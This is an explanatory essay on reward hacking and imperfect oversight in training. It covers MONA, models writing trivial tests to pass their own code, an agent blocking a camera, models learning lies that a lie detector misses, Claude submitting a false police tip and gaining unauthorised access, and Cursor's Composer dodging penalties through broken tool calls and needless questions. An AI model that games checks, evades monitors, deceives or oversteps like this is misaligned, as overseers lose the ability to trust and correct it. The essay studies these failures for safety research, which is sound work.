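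Direct exposure is fairly easy to find. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning to the grader, checking the grader's input in 100 random episodes has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem. An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would miss it at least 99 per cent of the time. Redwood suggests an automated test that can cover far more episodes. It replaces the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the reward changes. The test cannot detect the spillover that Drori and colleagues found, because a grader that sees only the output gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains.

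## Reward for the whole task compared with approval of each step

Reward targeting stops a penalty on the output from changing the reasoning that led to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that similarly separates all the steps of a task, so that no step gets credit or blame for what happens later. The method is called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Training is myopic because it ignores later rewards, so the foresight comes from an overseer, who approves each step according to how useful it seems likely to be.

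### Hacks that take several steps

Some reward hacks need only one action, such as flattering a user who then gives a high rating. In *multi-step reward hacking*, a policy earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an employee might persuade a manager to drop one check from the annual audit, then skip the work that the check covered. Dropping the check gains the employee nothing by itself, but if the check had stayed, the audit would have revealed the skipped work.

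A step here ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives, so a message of several thousand tokens can count as one step.

Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. An early action can weaken the evaluation of later ones, and a long strategy can lead to situations that no overseer has seen. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

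### The two objectives

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of:

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer could spend months researching the forecast, but must not use what happened after the action.

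To train a language model this way, the researchers cut each finished episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and apply the usual policy-gradient update. Each step's update therefore ignores later rewards, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. The model still sees its earlier steps and can carry out a long plan, but training strengthens each part of the plan only if that part earned reward or approval when the model did it.

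Giving every step its own score does not have this effect by itself, because ordinary training can use such process rewards and still credit each step with all the later scores. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same score for each step, so the methods differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

### What an agent has an incentive to influence

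The researchers prove a theorem about this difference using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from its action to that thing, and from that thing to a reward included in its objective.

Under ordinary training, each action affects the situations that follow, and every later reward counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, which can include how the overseer will evaluate it. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to influence only those and the immediate result of its action. It can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

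The theorem describes what the training objective favours, but a trained model doesn't always do what its objective favours. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a hack because of a disposition it acquired in some other way. The theorem also treats each step as a separate decision, although the same weights produce them all. Training on one step could therefore change behaviour at another through these shared weights, just as penalties on the output affected the reasoning.

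### Writing tests and then a program

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return, and then wrote the program.

A second copy of the model, whose weights stayed fixed, graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one was, and 0 if neither was. The grader did not consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

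Suppose the model writes a thorough set of tests in one attempt and an easy set in another. All the tests are valid and correct, but its program passes 70 per cent of the thorough set and all of the easy set. Leaving out the length penalty, the scores would be:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
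| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With the average as a baseline, ordinary training gives the easy tests an advantage of +0.15 and the thorough tests an advantage of −0.15. Under MONA, both advantages are zero.

Ordinary training assigns credit correctly here, because writing easy tests does cause a higher score later. A better method of credit assignment would only make the learner pick up the hack faster. MONA avoids the hack by not passing credit for the later score back to the step where the tests were written.

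Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests it had not written. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. The paper presents these results as curves and does not state final values.

Samples from the training show how the hack developed. Early on, a model asked for the smaller of two numbers wrote a program that returned the larger. After 300 to 400 training steps, the models trained by each method wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a single space.

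By about 500 training steps, ordinary training had produced obvious hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. The length penalty probably encouraged the hack, since leaving out the sorting made the program eight characters shorter and reduced the penalty by 0.016 points. Later in ordinary training, the model settled on writing programs that returned a fixed value, along with ten copies of a test that those programs passed.

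The model sometimes tried to hack during training under both methods, so MONA's success was not merely due to a lack of attempts. MONA's reward did not favour thorough tests, so their variety probably came from habits the model already had and that training left in place.

MONA also leaves a small incentive to write easy tests, because the model is more likely to get the expected output of a hard test wrong. For example, the MONA model made a mistake in capitalising "This is a test string". Such a mistake loses 0.7 of the test's point, and the model can avoid the risk by writing ten copies of a trivial test. This behaviour did not become dominant in the experiment, though it might in a longer one.

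The experiment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini had already trained heavily on similar problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

Other researchers have tried to prevent easy tests by changing which model writes them or how they are rewarded. *Code-A1* (2026) warns that a model writing both programs and tests will write trivial tests if it can see the programs. It therefore trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, with the second working against the first. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. This method needs trusted tests to identify the correct programs, and MONA's training did not use any.

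### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes ten moves and this hack takes twenty-five, the intended solution earns about 0.9 points and the hack about 1.75.

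*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from results that the original researchers released. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. After MONA training, it hacked in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

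The MONA agent also had an ideal overseer, with more complete knowledge of the right plan than a real overseer would usually have. To produce the approval, the researchers computed the best policy for pushing exactly one box into the hole, then calculated how well that policy would do from each position.

In another test, the agent started with a policy that always hacked. MONA training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. MONA can therefore correct a hack that an agent has already learned, at least when the approval is this good.

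The researchers then added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. MONA has a horizon of one step, and ordinary training has a horizon as long as the episode. With accurate forecasts, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to do the task well. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon, which also made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, they found a horizon that gave good performance without any hacking.

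An agent with no approval avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval, though it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Presumably, errors in the noisy approval sometimes made a step towards blocking the camera look useful.

The safe horizon also depended on the difficulty of the hack. In a version with partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate it cautiously.

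However, a longer horizon does not always increase the total reward. The researchers constructed a three-step example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two steps earns −91. The path that looks better over two steps ends in a large loss, which the one-step agent avoids by luck. A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a long hack if the first part happens to be rewarded quickly. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack.

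### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In an experiment on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to hide a forbidden fact in its summaries. MONA prevented this when the approval was a forecast, but not when a fixed model finished the task and the approval was based on a score of the result.

The test-writing task illustrates why. Suppose a fixed copy of the model writes a program for each set of tests, and the overseer approves the tests if this program passes. The model in training then gets no credit for the score of its own later program, but easy tests still earn more approval because the fixed copy's program is more likely to pass them. The theorem's diagram again has a path from the tests through a later result to a reward that counts.

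Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. The most restrictive overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect the less restrictive kind to often be the right choice, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one.

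Handing the forecast to a better predictor is riskier. If an overseer opened a prediction market on the final score, traders might notice that the tests were easy and correctly predict a high score. The price would then reward the hack, even if no trader thought the tests were good. Letting an AI system finish the task in a simulation is riskier still, though it wouldn't reward exploiting features of the real world that the simulation lacks. If the approval is the actual final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

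Waiting for results before judging an agent gives the overseer more information, but it also gives the agent's later actions more chance to influence the judgement. Some researchers prefer to show overseers the consequences first, since this can expose flattery that sounded helpful at the time. Farquhar and colleagues would still have overseers judge from forecasts, and would deal with flattery by other means. Their rule also excludes several popular ways of calculating step scores automatically from final results.

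### Replacing the ideal overseer

Heath tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve in the camera task. It consisted of two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It apparently got no box into the hole in most of the others. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may not be evidence of a good overseer.

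This agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task, to hack, or both.

Learning to recognise hacks from examples also requires someone to label the examples. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that overseers cannot recognise, so a realistic overseer would have to learn without those labels.

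### Costs and limits

Ordinary training maximises the measured total, so MONA will almost always score lower on it. Farquhar and colleagues accept the lower score. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn AlphaGo's famous move with MONA, because a human overseer would not have forecast the move's value.

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than an expert. Suppose the overseer can forecast exactly how well an expert would do after any given action. An agent that always chooses the action with the best combined reward and forecast will do at least as well as the expert, and better if the expert sometimes chooses a worse action. The proof assumes perfect forecasts and perfect training, which no real system has.

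Whether MONA is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how often ordinary training produces multi-step hacks. It produced no lasting one in an auction experiment that the researchers describe in an appendix. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. Both would have gained by letting the one with the higher limit win for a penny. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 a low one. But they went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the complicated training set-up was the cause.

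For 2025 systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA. But they expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents become more capable, especially if developers train against it. For example, an agent trying to make money might send ransomware, and a scanner might detect the malicious code. If detection lowers the reward, ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent would not learn this, because compressed code would not look more useful to the overseer. However, if the scanner's penalty counts towards the same step, compressing the code is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

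The test-writing task also allowed a single-step hack. The program could recognize each of the ten test inputs and return a stored answer instead of solving the general problem. The length penalty discouraged this, since a program with ten stored answers of 40 characters each would lose 0.8 points. Farquhar and colleagues say that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but admit that this might require extremely short steps for very capable systems.

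MONA also cannot teach a useful action whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the approval does not have to be perfect. Their grader ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, and the programs still improved. An agent could also explain its plan before the overseer decides, but this would make it easier to win approval for a bad action.

But the test-writing task required little foresight, since the program came immediately after the tests. The loan task also had only two steps per episode. On a task with a hundred steps, an overseer would have to judge half-finished work whose value might depend on dozens of later decisions.

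## Oversight that catches only some bad answers

In MONA's test-writing task, a grader scored every set of tests. In a real system, checking every answer carefully is often too expensive, so some bad answers go unnoticed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what a language model learns when a detector decides which answers get a careful check. Each answer is short and gets its own score without delay, so the main difficulty is that only some answers are checked carefully.

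### A detector and two groups of labellers

The researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one conversation, a fault has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the lie is that everything has been working normally.

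The detector is a simple classifier that reads the activity inside the model's network rather than its words. The researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the conversations, using correct labels for which answers were lies. It sends suspect answers to careful, expensive labellers who recognise lies. All other answers go to cheap labellers, who prefer a lie they haven't noticed to the truth. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups with fixed rewards:

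| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

A standard formula turns these rewards into a preference between the two answers:

probability of preferring the truth = e^(reward for truth) ÷ (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie))

A lie therefore loses to the truth 88 per cent of the time if it is caught, but wins 73 per cent of the time if it is not.

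### When lying pays

Suppose the overseer catches every lie with the same probability q, whatever the lie is. The average reward for lying is:

2 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 2 − 3q

The truth always earns 1, so lying earns more on average when 2 − 3q is greater than 1, or when q is below one third. A harsher penalty lowers this threshold. If a caught lie earned −7, the average for lying would be 2 − 9q, and lying would earn more than the truth only if the overseer caught fewer than one lie in nine.

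A detector can help labellers catch more lies with the same number of careful labels. Cundy and Gleave consider a set of 120,000 answers in which one in ten is a lie. Finding 300 lies to train a detector takes about 3,000 careful labels. If the detector then catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful answers, labellers must carefully review the 15,000 answers it flags, which brings the total to 18,000 labels. If they instead labelled 18,000 answers chosen at random, they would check only 15 per cent of the set, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55. (The paper prints 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the average reward for lying is −0.4.

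This comparison assumes that the model's lies stay the same during training. But a detector's catch rate is an average over many different lies, and training can move the model towards the ones it misses. In the following invented example, the detector catches 80 per cent of lies overall:

| Answer | Share of answers | Chance that the detector catches it | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
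| Truth | 50% | – | 1 | +0.70 |
| Lie that is easy to catch | 40% | 95% | −0.85 | −1.15 |
| Lie that is hard to catch | 10% | 20% | 1.4 | +1.10 |

The truth and the hard-to-catch lie both earn more than the average reward of 0.30, so the update makes both more likely. Suppose that later in training the easy-to-catch lies have gone, leaving 80 per cent truth and 20 per cent hard-to-catch lies. The model now lies less than half as often as it did at the start, but the average reward has risen to 1.08. The truth now has an advantage of −0.08 and the lie has an advantage of +0.32, so further training makes the model less honest.

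For honesty to earn more reward than lying, the overseer must therefore catch more than a third of each kind of lie that the learner could discover in training. Catching a third of lies on average is not enough. OpenAI had a similar problem when it penalised models for what their written reasoning revealed.

### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, which lied in about 22 per cent of its answers before training. The detector influenced only the labels, from which a separate *reward model* learned to predict the labellers' preferences. They then used GRPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores, sampling eight answers to each question.

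The study compared GRPO with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains directly on labelled pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO does not generate new answers during training, so the model cannot try a new kind of lie and learn from its score.

Three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 questions, show how much the outcome varied:

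| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The break-even calculation assumes lies of average detectability, but the model in the middle row learned to tell lies that were harder to catch. With a catch rate of 57 per cent, an average lie earns only 0.29, far less than the truth, yet the model's new lies went undetected often enough that it learned to lie almost all the time.

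With GRPO, models changed abruptly from mostly lying to mostly honest as the detector caught more lies. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research group where Cundy and Gleave work, reports that models lied in more than 85 per cent of answers when the detector caught 60 to 70 per cent of lies, and in less than 25 per cent when it caught more than 80 per cent.

With DPO, lying increased more gradually as the catch rate fell. The lying rate stayed below 25 per cent at the catch rates Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, though the summary gives lying rates of up to 65 per cent with weaker detectors. A model that lied exactly as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie in 12 per cent of answers if the detector caught every lie, and in 73 per cent if it caught none. The DPO models came much closer to this pattern than the GRPO models. They seem to have learned the labellers'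 general preference for lies without learning which lies the detector missed.

The result also depended on how far GRPO could move the model from its starting point. Trainers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of an earlier version. Here, the earlier version had learned to imitate the preferred answers. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. With a catch rate of about 68 per cent, raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. With a catch rate of about 91 per cent, the coefficient mattered much less.

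None of this removes the incentive to lie, since an uncaught lie earns a reward of 2 at every catch rate. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a sensitive detector works because it leaves too few uncaught lies in the training data. The reward model then has trouble telling them from caught lies, which earn −1, so it cannot guide the language model towards lies that escape detection. Their training set had 58,500 pairs of answers. A detector that catches 57 per cent of lies leaves about 25,000 uncaught, while one that catches 95 per cent leaves about 2,900.

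One result supports this explanation. When the reward model learned from the rewards themselves rather than from noisy preferences, training required a higher catch rate to produce honest models. But the explanation may be incomplete, because when the catch rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, lying rose from about 25 to 90 per cent, while the share of uncaught lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35 to 55 per cent.

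If honesty depends on the reward model failing to detect a pattern, a better learner might detect it. Cundy and Gleave also trained models with one and three billion weights. Models of all three sizes became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies, but the results varied too much to show a clear effect of size.

### Larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models in a follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model diverged from its starting point by about the same amount.

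When the detector caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14 per cent from the largest. The researchers tested every model at the same detector threshold, whatever threshold they had used in training, so these figures do not show how many lies the detector used in training would have missed. Undetected lying also fell with model size in the Qwen models when the detector caught a high share of lies. The trend was less reliable with weaker detectors, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

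Larger models did not improve because their reward models overlooked the uncaught lies. At catch rates of 80 per cent or less, larger reward models were more likely to score uncaught lies above honest answers, as the cheap labellers did. At higher catch rates, size made no clear difference to this preference. Models also tended to lie more when trained with reward models that favoured uncaught lies more strongly.

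The larger models already lied less after learning to imitate the preferred answers, before reinforcement learning began. In twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, this initial rate of lying and the reward model's preference had similar effects on how much the final model lied. The improvement with size is therefore encouraging for this method at a fixed divergence, but it doesn't show that larger models would stay honest if training could change them more. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their limit on divergence may be tighter than the limit in very aggressive training runs.

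A detector can also flag too many honest answers. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest answers for Llama and 1.9 per cent for Qwen. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on a different set of conversations, it wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent for Llama and between 43 and 67 per cent for Qwen. For every 60,000 honest answers from Qwen, that would mean about 1,140 unnecessary reviews with the DolusChat detector and at least 25,800 with the other.

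Another version of the method skips these reviews and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction p of truthful answers, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2p on average. Lying has a higher average reward when q is below (1 + 2p) ÷ 3, again assuming that all lies are equally easy to catch. This threshold is still one third with no false alarms, but it rises to two thirds if the detector flags half of truthful answers. In the experiments, the version without reviews worked about as well as the original when the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies.

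Both studies simplify the problem considerably. The labellers were formulas, every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie, and the conversation always contained the facts that exposed the lie. The exact thresholds would probably differ in other settings.

### What to do with unchecked episodes

When trainers can't check every episode, the safest choice is to check a random sample and train only on those episodes. Because the sample is random, the average update points in the same direction as it would if they checked every episode.

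However, learning is slower. In the earlier example of a useful choice and a useless one, the difference due to luck shrank to a twentieth of the real effect after 10,000 episodes. If the overseer checks one episode in a hundred, reaching that point takes a million episodes. Rare behaviour is even harder to correct. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 episodes, those million episodes contain about a hundred cases, and the overseer sees about one of them.

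Leaving out unchecked episodes also removes the one-third threshold, which exists only because uncaught lies earn 2. If every score comes from a careful and accurate check, a lie earns −1 and the truth earns 1. Training then favours the truth even if the overseer checks only one answer in a thousand, as long as it picks which answers to check at random.

To avoid wasting the unchecked episodes, many developers score them with a substitute, such as a quick human rating. The model then learns whatever the substitute rewards. Suppose careful labellers check a random tenth of the answers and less careful labellers score the rest, using Cundy and Gleave's rewards. A lie earns 1.7 on average and the truth earns 1, so collecting more episodes only makes the model learn to lie more reliably.

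Scores from cheap labellers do no such harm if their errors don't favour bad behaviour. If the labellers gave an unnoticed lie 1 point, the same as the truth, lying would earn 1 − 2q on average, so honesty would score higher with any amount of random checking. Cheap labellers can also provide information that a few careful checks cannot. Cundy and Gleave point out that users can often tell whether an answer solved their problem, which helps to distinguish good honest answers from poor ones.

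The model can also learn to avoid checks if its behaviour affects which episodes the overseer examines. This can happen even when the trainer discards unchecked episodes, as the coding-tool company Cursor found when it left out episodes with invalid tool calls. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 on an average task and 0.2 on a hard one, and the trainer uses 0.7 as the baseline for both. Attempting the hard task then has an average advantage of −0.5, so training makes attempts less likely. Discarded episodes don't change the weights, so an action that gets the episode discarded becomes more likely as attempts become less likely. GRPO would largely prevent this by comparing attempts at the same task, but a product in use often gets only one attempt at each user's request.

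In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the cheap labellers rewarded lies, and the content of an answer determined whether it got a careful check. Adding random checks would help with the second problem. If careful labellers also reviewed a random fifth of the answers that the detector passed, the chance of catching the hard-to-catch lie in the earlier example would rise from 20 to 36 per cent, just enough for honesty to earn more reward than lying. For a lie that the detector never caught, they would have to review a random sample of more than a third of the answers it passed.

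### Bad actions found months later

Developers sometimes discover a bad action long after it happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

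The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website's records listed it as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip. The incident shows how late an overseer can learn about an action, but not what a model learns from late feedback.

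An earlier incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of Claude's work for cases where it had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic noticed the missing records in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

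It then searched about 481 million records in two stages. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million records, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. Claude's review identified the same four incidents as serious and no others. Searching in two stages makes it practical to cover so many records, but the closer review can find only what the initial scan selects.

If a trainer updates a model before an overseer finds a bad action, that action counts as uncaught in that update. Suppose every lie is equally easy to catch, and an overseer eventually catches 60 per cent of lies but only 20 per cent before the update. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, the average reward for lying is 1.4 at the update, but it would be 0.2 if the overseer had caught all 60 per cent by then.

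The trainer could correct the scores later, but adding the usual −1 would not be enough. A lie that had already earned 2 would still total 1, the same as the truth. Replacing the original reward with −1 would take a correction of −3, and the model's weights would probably have changed by then.

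## Training on users' reactions

A person watching a system can react to what it does within a second, but a system that acts several times a second takes several more actions in that time. Researchers had to deal with this delay well before anyone trained language models on their users' reactions.

### Button presses and reaction times

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict how much approval each action would get in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add in the approval it expects later, because the trainer is supposed to consider an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. MONA's overseers later had the same task. The program learns nothing from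 moments when the trainer presses neither key, since the trainer may have looked away.

One test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car sits between two steep hills and must rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press was aimed at a single recent action and divided it according to how likely each action was to be the target:

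credit for an action = probability that the trainer's delay falls within the time the action occupied

These credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, since people can't respond in less than about 0.2 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, the credits are:

| When the action took place (seconds before the key press) | Credit |
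|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

The program multiplies its predicted approval for each action by that action's credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the key press. It then corrects its predictions by a fraction of the error, and actions with more credit influence the correction more. The latest action gets no credit because the trainer had no time to react to it, whereas a simple fading trace would give it the most.

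Nineteen people trained the car. On average, their programs did better over the first five episodes than a conventional reinforcement-learning program tuned to do well over twenty episodes. After the first five, they did about as well as the conventional program. The programs of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the conventional one.

Knox and Stone had nine people train a program to play Tetris. The program placed less than one piece per second, so the trainers could judge each placement. By the third game, it cleared about 66 lines per game. Other methods had learned almost nothing by then, but some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Quick human judgements therefore helped the program learn early but did not produce the best player. Knox and Stone left open what to do when the results of an action come too late for the trainer to judge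 it on the spot.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor now trains a language model partly on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, works on customers' real projects, and Cursor's software converts what the customers do in response into rewards. Cursor does most of its training on simulated projects, but it also uses real ones because it finds users much harder to simulate than computers.

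Each round of live training starts with billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version. Cursor calculates the rewards, updates the weights and runs tests to check that the new version has not become worse at anything important. If it passes, customers start using it. The round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of customers. With live training, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the customer's code, and customers were 3.13 per cent less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. The agent also responded 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of customers or the margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter in practice.

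### Actions that escaped a bad score

Live training also taught Composer two habits that Cursor did not want. The first was making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which Composer learned because Cursor initially discarded every example that contained an invalid call. In the earlier example of this incentive, an attempt at the hard task had an average advantage of −0.5, while a discarded episode did not change the weights.

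Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores 0 and the baseline is still 0.7, its advantage is −0.7. A real attempt at the hard task still has an advantage of −0.5, so it is now the better choice.

The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer to clarify the request. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never gave way to an incentive to edit. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply.

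Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk, but a simple example shows how it could arise. Suppose a bad edit scores −1, and a good edit and a question both score 0. Asking then scores better on average than making any edit that might be bad. If a good edit scores 1 instead, asking scores better on average only when the edit is more likely to be bad than good. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but does not say what the change was.

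The broken call removed a likely failure from the training data, and asking the question avoided an edit that might have been penalized. Both are problems of coverage, so a faster reaction from the customer would not have solved either.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because customers with work to do will complain about a model that cheats. They describe each attempted hack as in effect a bug report, but this is true only if someone examines it. The rewards calculated from customers' behaviour had encouraged Composer to ask needless questions, and Cursor found the problem by watching how often Composer edited code.

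### The cost of stale data

Each round takes only about five hours, so the training data stay on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that customers' reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. They expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

For example, suppose customers like explanations of about 200 words and the model writes 400. Their reactions will favour shorter explanations. After a few updates, the model writes 200 words, and fresh reactions would discourage further cuts. But the old data contain hardly any 100-word explanations, so the model can't learn from them that 100 words is too short. If Cursor kept training on the old data, the explanations could keep shrinking.

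Simulated training can produce stale data too, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company limits this. After every update, the training machines send the new weights to the machines that generate episodes, which can switch to them mid-episode. The last tokens of a long episode may therefore come from a newer version of the model than the first ones. To save time, the training machines send only the changes to the weights, which they can compress to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights.

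The machines that generate Composer 2's responses and the machines that train it can compute different probabilities for the same token, even when their weights are identical. The model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and tiny rounding differences can cause the two sets of machines to use different experts. The training machines then calculate the wrong probability for the token. To reduce this error, the generating machines record which experts they used, and the training machines mostly use the same ones.

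Longer tasks will make stale data harder to avoid. Customers currently react within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours. If a customer gives an agent a ten-hour job, two newer versions of the model may be in use by the time anyone sees the result. Cursor would then have to train on data from an older version or release new versions less often.

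An agent would also get fewer judgements, perhaps one verdict on twenty edits where it now gets a reaction to each. Jackson and colleagues expect that verdict to be more reliable, because the customer can see whether the finished work does its job. It would still not show which edit was at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes placing written hints at the faulty step for this reason.

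### Praise that came too early

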